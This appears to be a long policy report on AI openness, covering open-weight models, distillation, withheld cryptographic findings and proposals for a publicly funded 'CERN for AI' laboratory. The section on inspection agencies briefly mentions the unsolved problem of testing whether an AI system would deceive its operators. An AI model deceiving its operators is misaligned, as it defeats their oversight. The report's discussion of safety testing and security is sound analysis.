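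The long-run argument concerns AI that matches or exceeds humans, and it is much less favourable:

1. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them will be close to the lead.
2. A leader with close rivals can't pause without losing its lead. If a safety measure takes six months to build and test once the AI works, a less careful developer may get ahead in that time.
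3. The leader also can't accept a safety measure that makes its AI much slower or less capable.
4. Openness about code and science therefore makes it more likely that the winner skips such measures.

Openness might also leave less time to prepare. Safety researchers would probably share most of their work anyway, so extra openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research. Bostrom considered this a weaker effect.

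The main long-run benefit of openness is that it makes a small group less likely to keep the gains from advanced AI for itself. Bostrom doubted that openness would always prevent this. If compute is the scarce resource, open algorithms favour whoever is already rich. If the last step is a single clever idea, a small group could add it to everyone else's published work and win. He also didn't expect rival AIs to keep each other in check reliably, because AIs built with shared code may share its flaws. He concluded that openness about safety methods and goals is probably good, but that openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities could be dangerous.

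The leading companies have since become much more secretive, but three of them are still close together at the top. Secrecy has not given any of them a large enough lead to pause safely. This doesn't refute Bostrom, since full openness might have brought in even more competitors, but it does mean developers can expect less from secrecy. Gan's race model is more favorable to openness than Bostrom's argument, but only if every company publishes everything at once.

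Bostrom wrote mostly about ideas and code, whereas the current dispute is mostly about weights. Releasing weights gives people a finished model without the cost of training it, so it helps users, including criminals, more directly than it helps a rival take the lead.

### Why companies open or close their models

A company can profit from giving a model away if it sells something people use with it. Bostrom's example is a software firm that gives away its program and charges for support. Amazon rents out compute, so it can gain from its open-weight model Ergo even if nobody pays for the model. Free models also attract outside developers, who build tools and find faults.

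An open release can also hurt a rival by lowering the price the rival can charge. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. A company that trails the leaders has the most to gain from this tactic because it has little closed-model revenue to lose.

China's government has further reasons to support open models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that cheap open models spread AI through Chinese factories, logistics and robotics, which then produce data for better models. The House committees add that state funds and subsidised compute help Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

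Companies can stop releasing their models openly when their interests change. People can keep the weights they already have, but they can't count on getting the next version. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. It lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way, although Alibaba has released many other Qwen models openly. According to the House committees, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the best models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the long-term viability of Chinese developers' business strategies as uncertain.

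Companies also keep models closed to prevent misuse. The committees say Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Five months later, an American developer reported that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. That developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also identified the model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. If the comparison is right, keeping Mythos Preview closed gave defenders about five months to prepare, which helped only if they used the time.

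Keeping a strong model closed both protects revenue and limits misuse, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more to a company. They can learn more from whether it releases a model or finding that is dangerous but worth little money, or one that is valuable but harmless.

### Does open AI still depend on a few companies?

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), Widder, Whittaker and West argue that openness alone doesn't spread power over AI. They accept that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a system. But building a large model also requires compute, data and a lot of human labour, and a few companies control most of these resources. The same companies created the most popular programming tools for AI, and they benefit when outsiders improve those tools or learn to build products that work with them. The researchers also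 warn that companies use the good reputation of open-source software to argue against regulation.

One answer to this argument is that running a model takes far less compute than training it, and the cassava model can run on just a phone. A company with the weights can rent machines from the cheapest cloud provider or use its own.

Followers need much less compute than leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, and that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as many. The two models score nearly the same on Epoch's capabilities index, at 148 and 147. Kimi came out six months later, so Moonshot could learn from earlier models. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it were several times too high, Grok 4 would still have used much more compute than Kimi.

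These answers work well for people who want to use AI or build a good model slightly behind the frontier. But Widder and colleagues still seem right that reaching the frontier first takes enormous compute, and these answers don't show otherwise. A government that wants to spread power over frontier AI would have to provide compute as well as publish models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

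The most careful government measurement of how far open models trail the frontier comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months.

In CAISI's statistical model, the chance that an AI model solves a task depends on the AI model's capability minus the task's difficulty, and 200 extra points of capability triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds of success, so it should solve around 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

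The difference between CAISI's results and DeepSeek's came mostly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on public mathematics problems, scoring 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one set. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to rule out a faulty set-up. CAISI's estimate is therefore more credible than DeepSeek's, though it covers only one company's model.

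Other measurements give smaller gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for January to May 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. For cyber skills, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Measured by | What they compared | Date | Gap |
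|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, on many benchmarks | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks models can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber skills | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
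| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a general index | December 2026 | 3 months |

The table's rows measure different things, so the drop from eight months to three does not show a steady narrowing. Raschka's figures for individual models on their release dates show no clear trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. In late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. Kimi's gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December only because 29 days had passed since its release.

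### American companies and Chinese models

American companies often choose Chinese open-weight models for ordinary business reasons. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the developers anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models.

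Price helps explain the choice. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

The two House committees' Republican chairs, in their report of 20 November 2026, compare the trend with Huawei's network equipment, which spread through rural America because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar Chinese equipment. The chairs think AI models will be even harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it and rename it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released its Composer 2 model and only later disclosed that it was based on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

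The comparison is weaker in other ways. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Alibaba also can't switch off the copy Airbnb already has. The more serious concern is that a model might contain flaws that ordinary tests miss. These are easier to look for in a model with open weights than in a closed Chinese service, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a large model has none.

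DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. That is expensive, but many closed American models would take as long to replace.

The chairs don't want American companies to give up open models. Their recommendations include a national programme to build American open models, a record of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Amazon released Ergo 11 days after the report, but by Raschka's measure Ergo is still about three months behind Kimi.

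### The dispute over distillation

Even a closed company reveals something about its model whenever it sells an answer. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. The House committees accuse major Chinese developers of distilling American models through fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that three US security agencies made the same accusation in September 2026 against six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

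Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. In written testimony to the House select committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood described it as part of a state-backed campaign of theft.

People disagree about how much distilling American models has helped Chinese developers. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The size of the gap can't settle this, because a developer that copied American models would be some months behind them, and so would one that did its own research with fewer chips. Better evidence would be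 whether Chinese progress slows after American companies block the accounts used for distillation.

If a public laboratory offered its model as a service, others could distill that model too. The laboratory would have less reason to object than a company would, unless its government had founded it to stay ahead of other countries.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The hardest decisions about openness concern findings that are both important to the public and useful to attackers. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that the two companies independently discovered flaws in cryptographic algorithms that internet users rely on, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so the remedy is to move to different algorithms.

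The companies told the US government first. They have not named the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, are unaffected. Both had planned to finish moving to those standards several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

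Anthropic had been much more open about its July attacks, which affected no system in use, and on 30 November it published four papers on another branch of cryptography. It published some cryptographic findings and withheld others, depending largely on whether people relied on the algorithms.

Outsiders have to take the new findings partly on trust. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). That is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, but it doesn't let a bank in Brazil judge how urgently it needs to act.

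Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser is an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, a fact disclosed in the essay. She wants AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate, and accepts that defenders sometimes need time before a finding becomes public. But she thinks nobody can count on mathematical discoveries staying within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

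Two companies found weaknesses separately, which gives Goldwasser's argument some support. But both had unreleased frontier models, so their findings provide less evidence about what an adversary with weaker models could do. Slower research might still delay such an adversary's success. Goldwasser also attributes the strength of modern cryptography to decades of open scrutiny, and researchers can't scrutinise methods they haven't seen. Her reasons therefore support delaying publication much more strongly than permanent secrecy.

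### What should an open public laboratory have done?

If a public laboratory required to publish everything had found these weaknesses, everyone would have learned immediately which algorithms to abandon, and independent experts could have checked the result. No single government would have gained a secret advantage. The US government, whose agencies spy as well as defend, now knows about weaknesses in systems that people around the world use.

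But attackers would have read the paper too, and they could probably have acted faster than hospitals and banks could replace their systems. If the weaknesses affect encryption, attackers could also have read messages they had already recorded, which no later upgrade can prevent. The harm would have fallen mostly on people who had no say in the decision. The laboratory should therefore have withheld the method for a time, much as the companies did.

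The laboratory could still have been more accountable than they were. It could have set a publication date and required an independent panel to approve any extension. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. Ninety days from the joint statement is 5 March 2027, which may fall before even Anthropic and OpenAI have finished moving their own systems, so this case needs longer. The laboratory could also have published a digital fingerprint of its paper, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the contents but would let anyone confirm later that nobody had altered them.

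Withholding the paper would not be enough if the laboratory also released the weights of the model that made the discovery, because others could use it to find the weaknesses again. An open laboratory would need to test for such abilities before each release and be willing to hold a model back. Even then, other developers' open-weight models may reach the same ability within months, so the delay would mainly give people time to replace the vulnerable algorithms.

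Public ownership would change the reasons for secrecy more than the need for it. A laboratory that sells nothing has no revenue to protect, so outsiders could more easily believe that it was withholding a finding for safety. But a laboratory under a defence ministry might want to keep the weaknesses secret to exploit them. A security agency might also press a public laboratory to stop the research altogether, as the US agency reportedly asked the two companies to do. Openness and public ownership are separate choices, as Moonshot's open weights and El Capitan's classified work illustrate. A legislature that wants both therefore has to write the publication rules into the laboratory's founding law, including who can grant exceptions and when those exceptions expire.

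## Designs for a publicly funded frontier laboratory

Many people who want a public laboratory for frontier AI propose a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose founding treaty has included publication rules since 1953. They use the name for at least four different institutions, and a good argument for one can be a poor argument for another.

### How CERN works

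Twelve European countries founded CERN because none of them could match American or Soviet physics alone. The main rules in CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) are these:

- CERN does fundamental research in particle physics and no military work. It must publish its results or make them generally available in some other way.
- Each member state has one vote on the governing council. A simple majority settles ordinary questions, but the budget needs two thirds of the states voting. A major new programme or a new director-general needs two thirds of all members, and a new member state needs unanimity.
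- Contributions depend on each state's average national income over three years. The council can cap any one state's share or reduce a poorer state's.
- States choose which programmes to join, and pay only for those.
- Staff may not take instructions from any government.

Hoos and Irgens (2026), two leaders of a confederation of European AI laboratories, write in *The European Commission is playing with words* that each country sends one political and one scientific delegate.

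Each state has one vote, however much it pays. Suppose the four richest of 12 members pay 80% of the costs. The other eight have exactly two thirds of the votes, enough to pass a budget that all four oppose. The rich states' main protections are the cap on contributions and the right to leave a programme after any agreed minimum period. A frontier AI laboratory would strain this arrangement more, because a country paying a quarter of a €10 billion annual budget would risk €2.5 billion a year with only one vote.

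### What carries over to AI

Much of how CERN is set up would suit an AI laboratory. A treaty can protect funding from the next election, and member governments can more easily trust staff who don't answer to any one of them. Hoos and Irgens also value that scientists work at CERN for a time and then take what they have learned home.

CERN has no commercial rival. It could spend a decade building its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, without worrying that a company would finish one first, and no company tried to recruit its physicists by offering them a larger one. A publicly funded AI laboratory would compete for staff with companies that offer shares as well as salaries, and its machines would become outdated much faster than an accelerator, because AI chips fall behind within a few years.

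CERN's results also aren't products. Publishing the mass of a particle doesn't take customers from anyone or help criminals, but releasing a frontier model's weights could do both. An AI laboratory would therefore need exceptions to CERN's publication rule. The rule against military work would also be less effective, because an army could use a general-purpose model built for civilians.

Chatham House, a London think tank, expects that an AI laboratory could grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects, because a data centre can start with some of its chips and add more. A particle accelerator is useless until it is nearly complete.

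### Four institutions with one name

Wright, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, complained in 2023 that proposals were vague and often left it unclear whether the goal was safety or greater capability. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) separates the two, with one body to spread access to frontier AI and another to bring leading researchers together on safety. Later proposals fall into four groups:

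| Institution | What it would produce | What it would need from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | Its own frontier models | Experienced staff, and often money |
| Safety laboratory | Tests, tools and research on the risks of AI | Access to their best models |
| Shared research centre | Compute and a common workplace for academics | Very little |
| Merger | One frontier project in place of many | Their staff, chips and secrets |

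### A public competitor

The most detailed plan for a competitor comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose spending €30–35 billion over three years. Their central estimate is €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A mark-up on the price of the chips |
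| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts of computing equipment |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |

Their stated assumptions actually give about €0.9 billion for energy and €5.6 billion for connections, but the two differences nearly cancel out.

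The bigger problem is that the plan's size was chosen in 2024, to match leading companies by 2026. Anthropic's purchases and leases for the next year alone come to several times the plan's €10.5 billion a year. A laboratory with the same aim would cost far more today.

Juijn and colleagues suggest three to ten European research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour. They don't want Europe to copy the American companies, which have more experience and better machines. The laboratory's leaders would divide the compute among the programmes. The laboratory would also train large general models to earn income and gain experience.

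A shorter article by Reddel and Pataki, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, lists four essentials: scale, entrepreneurial leadership, security and benefit-sharing. The leadership would include a chief scientist whom others want to work for, someone from industry who has built large data centres, and a chair who can handle governments. For security, the laboratory would protect dangerous models and sensitive findings but keep most research open. It would share the benefits by paying its members dividends from model sales and giving them access to its data and research.

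*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the same think tank, sets out how the laboratory would be governed. Some programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, as they do at America's ARPA research agencies. In-house teams would do the work that needed secrecy or close cooperation. Member countries would keep final control through a board. Two groups of independent experts would advise on whether the work served the mission and on when to scale up or release a model. The first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada.

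Unlike CERN, which has its own treaty, the laboratory in this design would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body, and it would take money from companies. Both differences matter to Hoos and Irgens, who want a laboratory that neither industry nor the European Commission controls. They say that CERN takes only public money to protect its decisions from private interests. CERN's convention does allow gifts, if the donor's conditions are consistent with CERN's purposes.

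*Airbus for AI*, by Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), rejects CERN as a model for a public competitor to private AI companies. Tan and colleagues argue that research consortia have the wrong incentives for making products, since each member pursues its own research agenda, and that the resulting models go largely unused. They propose a Public AI Company owned by countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain, each of which would contribute a national laboratory or company. The members would train base models together and sell access through one service, and each would adapt the models to its own language and run them in its own data centres.

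The name comes from Airbus, the aircraft maker that France, Germany, Britain and Spain built up to compete with Boeing. Airbus settled much of the bargaining over who got the work by giving Britain the wings, Germany the fuselage and Spain the tail. AI work is harder to divide. Countries can split up data collection, testing and customer service, but one team has to make most of the decisions in a training run. Tan and colleagues suggest starting with four laboratories instead of 20, and building demand for existing open models before spending $2 billion on a new one. This is cheaper and less risky than the Centre for Future Generations' plan, but it would leave the company behind the frontier for some time.

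### A safety laboratory or a shared research centre

In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, favours one devoted to safety. It would supply things such as reliability tests, auditing tools and data for detecting bias, which help every developer but which no single developer has enough reason to pay for.

Chatham House sees promise in this version but doubts it would be enough. The laboratory probably wouldn't own the most capable models, so it would depend on companies to share them, and they might refuse or delay. Safety researchers might also learn less in Geneva than they would sitting next to the people who train the models. And some harms appear only when a hospital or an employer starts using a system, conditions that laboratory tests can't easily reproduce.

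Like METR's staff at Anthropic, a treaty laboratory would need a developer's permission to study its models, unless the laboratory's member states also passed laws requiring developers to give it access. It could still do some work without permission. Chatham House notes that research into how models work internally may not need the newest models, and anyone can study open-weight models.

The shared research centre would require the least from companies. Since 2018, CLAIRE, the confederation that Hoos and Irgens lead, has called in its *CERN for AI* for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure, together with research and early-stage development. Unlike ordinary academic access to supercomputers, the centre would also bring researchers together in one place. Hoos and Irgens complain that the European Commission uses the CERN label for scattered supercomputers and research grants, which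 lack CERN's treaty, independence and central site.

Hoos and Irgens's proposal is the closest of the four to CERN, and the easiest to defend as a way to widen the range of research. It could do useful work without catching up with anyone. They also promise that it would restore Europe's technological sovereignty, but a research centre can do that only if someone turns its findings into models that Europeans choose to use.

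### Merging frontier work

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a much larger change. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, wants a growing coalition of companies and countries to pool their work in a single civilian project, which would eventually lead the field. It would proceed roughly in this order:

1. Build chips and data centres secure enough to stop even the most capable governments from stealing a model.
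2. Work together on safety, and agree on a plan for going well beyond human intelligence.
3. Train the more capable models.
4. Distribute smaller versions of them around the world.

Security comes before capability because otherwise someone less cautious could steal whatever the project built. In favor of merging, Brundage argues that the best security and safety engineers currently help only one company each, and that a project with a large lead would have time to stop and fix problems. He also thinks people exposed to the risks of superhuman AI are owed a share of its benefits.

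Brundage isn't sure his plan is right, and says it lacks the detail that governments and companies would need before joining. The project might have to keep researchers from seeing one another's findings, so that someone who left couldn't take everything to a rival, but that could make the project harder for outsiders to trust. Governments would also have to help with security without turning a civilian project into a military one.

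A stricter proposal, MAGIC, would make the merger compulsory. According to *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, it would outlaw high-risk AI development everywhere except at one international facility. The ban would remove the outside competitors that Brundage's voluntary coalition would have to stay ahead of, but only if governments could detect and stop secret projects.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a more gradual route. The United States, its allies and AI companies would start with a pilot project, invest more if it worked, and later bring in the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Until then, an American-led project could look to China like an attempt to win the AI race.

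Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, has argued instead for a network of public laboratories in several countries. Tan and colleagues cite his 2023 work in support of pooling resources without giving one country all the power. If one laboratory in such a network misused its models, the others would have the expertise to notice and respond. But each would need to protect its own copies of the weights, and the laboratories might compete unless they agreed on how fast to develop new models.

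Some company leaders like the idea of joint work in principle. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every other developer agreed to one. He answered "I think so", and described an international equivalent of CERN in which the world's best researchers would take the final steps toward human-level AI together. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the exchange, along with a newsletter's comment that his answer was easy to give when nobody expected the condition to be met. Hassabis said a pause would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards. His remarks show that he would like a merger to be possible, but they don't commit Google to anything.

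### Does public money free the research agenda?

Supporters of a public laboratory mainly argue that public money would let researchers work on what companies neglect, that pooling funds would raise enough money, and that shared governance would earn public trust.

The claim about research priorities is strongest for work whose benefits a laboratory cannot keep to itself, such as a safety method that would help its rivals just as much. Juijn and colleagues add that companies tend to copy one another, so their approaches could all fail for the same reason. A public laboratory could try several other approaches at once.

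But the largest proposals don't remove the need for sales. Juijn and colleagues consider it unrealistic to take the whole sum from the EU budget, and suggest that member states borrow together or that companies provide much of the capital. They accept that joint borrowing would require a laboratory that can pay for itself. If members borrowed €31.5 billion at 3% and repaid it over 20 years, the payments would be about €2.1 billion a year, not including the cost of running the laboratory or replacing its chips. Anthropic's investors expect profits much larger than that, so the laboratory's managers would have more freedom than a company's, but they would still have a financial reason to prefer a coding assistant to a malaria model.

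Company partners could add to this pressure. Juijn and colleagues warn that some might sacrifice trustworthiness for speed, and want the laboratory's leaders to prevent it. That would be difficult if those partners had supplied much of the money.

Tan and colleagues deliberately accept commercial pressure, because a public model that nobody uses produces little public benefit. This is a fair response to the criticism that public laboratories write papers and neglect users. But it weakens the claim that their company would choose very different work without governments paying it to.

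Governments may also have their own priorities, such as contracts for local firms, a model that works in their language, or a visible success before an election. CERN's rule that governments may not instruct its staff gives some protection, but ministers can still influence the agenda when they vote on programmes and budgets. A research centre with a long-term grant and no products to sell has the best chance of setting its own agenda, but is also the least likely to build a frontier model.

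### Can pooling reach the needed scale?

Europe could afford a laboratory costing €10.5 billion a year, but the money would be very hard to find. The laboratory would cost more than three quarters as much as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, which has just over €95 billion for seven years, or about €13.6 billion a year. Political enthusiasm hasn't yet led to funding on this scale. The joint European laboratory announced in December 2026 will start with a little over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

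The money also has to be concentrated in a few places. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, so scattering them across a continent slows the run. Juijn and colleagues want one site for researchers and at most five for data centres, linked by fast connections, which would leave most of the union's 27 countries with neither. As an example of giving every country a share, they cite a language-model programme with less than €100 million for 16 countries, or about €6 million each.

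Dividends and remote access to the models could compensate countries without a site, but these benefits come later and are less certain than a construction project. A fixed formula for contributions settles in advance how much each country pays. CERN's convention has no similar formula for dividing up sites and contracts, and negotiations over those could outlast the useful life of the chips.

A treaty takes time even without a fight over sites. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* traces the laboratory to a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in 1949. Countries signed the convention in 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. Five years was quick for a treaty organisation, but several generations of frontier models would become obsolete in that time. Marcus made his first proposal nine years ago. The EU legal form that Petropoulos and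 colleagues prefer might be faster, since it wouldn't need a new treaty.

For most staff, pay is a smaller obstacle than critics sometimes suggest, because an average of €500,000 per person is generous for a public body. The few people who know how to lead a frontier training run are harder to recruit. Juijn and colleagues count on a large supply of compute to attract them, but that would work only if the laboratory had about as much compute as the companies. The proposal's 2024 budget no longer buys that much.

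If the project fell behind, it could rent out its chips. Juijn and colleagues are right that this would limit the loss, and Anthropic's recent spending on short-term compute shows that a rental market exists. But the price of ageing chips could fall sharply, especially if companies were selling spare capacity at the same time.

### Would shared governance earn trust?

A council of many countries would be harder for one shareholder or president to control than a company or a national laboratory. Chatham House thinks CERN's mixture of governments and scientists also protects it from corporate influence. Outsiders might reasonably trust such a council more than a private board, but countries without a vote would have less reason to trust it, particularly if the members kept the best models for themselves.

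Trust would also depend on protecting the models from theft. Juijn and colleagues use a security scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from level 1, enough to stop amateurs, to level 5, which might stop a top-priority operation by the most capable state agencies. They recommend starting with levels 3 and 4 for sensitive work, and say the laboratory may need level 5 later. Brundage proposes reaching level 5 before combining everyone's best research.

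Brundage's order is better for a frontier laboratory. If the laboratory succeeded, foreign intelligence agencies would probably make it a top priority, and its staff from many countries would give them many people to try to recruit. But extreme security takes time and restricts the openness that makes CERN easy to trust. A centre that worked mainly with published models would have much less to steal.

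A public competitor might also make companies go faster, as an extra developer can in Gan's race model. Supporters reply that their laboratory would pursue trustworthiness rather than speed. This is believable for a laboratory with a few unusual research programmes and no need to win customers, but less so for one that must catch up with American companies, repay its lenders and deliver what Reddel and Pataki call a possible "multi-trillion euro market share". Even if its managers started with different motives from those of company managers, they would face much the same deadlines.

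### Would an inspection agency do more for safety?

Some critics think a public laboratory would distract governments from the more urgent task of agreeing on limits that no developer may cross and creating an agency to check compliance. They argue that governments would most likely fund a laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies. Dangerous abilities would therefore appear first in another developer's model, and careful work at the public laboratory wouldn't oblige that developer to stop. In their view, a merger of the leading companies would help much more, but rivals who struggle to agree on a pace are unlikely to agree to become one organisation.

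The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. Belfield describes an AI version that would grow out of existing national safety institutes. The institutes would first test frontier models, then develop common safeguards, monitor whether countries followed them, and eventually inspect data centres. Under a separate agreement, only countries with approved regulation could import the most advanced chips.

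Belfield thinks this could work because AI depends on a few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

The weak point is deciding which models to inspect. Belfield would select them mainly by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations that would rise over time. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used more than that to train Grok 4, but Moonshot used far less for Kimi K2.5, which scored about as well. An agency using only this threshold would have inspected Grok 4 and missed Kimi. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would weaken his case. Inspectors would also need to test what models can do, including models from developers too small to attract attention.

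Supporters of a public laboratory can fairly say that such testing requires research. An IAEA inspector knows what to look for in a uranium plant, but nobody has a complete test for whether an AI system would deceive its operators. A safety laboratory could develop better tests and train inspectors who have never worked for the companies they inspect. Chatham House treats a CERN for AI as a possible complement to regulators and standards bodies, not a replacement.

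The disagreement depends largely on whether people think governments already know enough to set useful limits and lack only the will to enforce them, or think safety is mainly an unsolved scientific problem. The first view supports prioritizing the agency, while the second gives more reason to fund a laboratory. For the next few years, the critics have the stronger argument against a public laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, since even imperfect inspections would reach the companies whose models are most dangerous. Their argument is much weaker against a safety laboratory, which would cost far less and make the inspections better.

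Regulation also doesn't address neglected benefits. An agency can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it can't make anyone build a useful one for patients who have no money. Even a public laboratory a year behind the frontier could build one.

Several company leaders say they prefer inspection. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have called for an international body like the IAEA, and Dario Amodei has called for limits with enforcement. Their support makes an agency more feasible, but an agency would also let them keep their companies, which gives them a reason to prefer it to a merger.

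Belfield doesn't treat the choice as exclusive, and his order of events lets national institutes start joint testing now, before anyone has agreed on a site or budget for a laboratory. If countries later wanted to merge their frontier projects, they would need to confirm that nobody had kept a secret one, which an agency with working inspections could do.

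## What academic and public consortia have built so far

No laboratory on the scale of these proposals exists yet, but groups of universities, non-profits and public agencies have been training language models together since 2021. Some of them publish far more about their work than the leading companies do. None of their models was among the best when it came out.

### BLOOM, OLMo and Apertus

The first large attempt was BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). More than 1,000 researchers, mostly volunteers, worked on it through BigScience, a year-long workshop that the AI company Hugging Face coordinated. French public bodies gave them computing time worth about €3 million on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris, where the model trained on 384 chips for almost four months.

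BLOOM was far larger than the models anyone could download for free at the start of 2022, and it covered 46 human languages. But OpenAI had built GPT-3, a model of the same size, two years earlier. When Stanford researchers compared 30 language models later in 2022, BLOOM ranked below the original GPT-3. Their tests were mostly in English, which made up only about 30% of BLOOM's training data, so the ranking probably understates how useful BLOOM was to speakers of other languages. BigScience ended soon after the release and never trained a successor.

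The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has kept going for longer. It relies on partners, though it isn't a consortium. In 2024 it trained one copy of its first OLMo model on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland. OLMo 2 32B followed in March 2025 and OLMo 3 that November. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia together promised Ai2 $152 million for open models for scientists, with slightly over half coming from Nvidia.

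Ai2 publishes the weights, training data and code for its OLMo models, along with versions saved during training. This lets outsiders do things they couldn't do with the weights alone, such as tracing a sentence the model wrote back to matching passages in its training data. Ai2 reported that OLMo 2 32B beat GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model then eight months old, on a set of standard tests.

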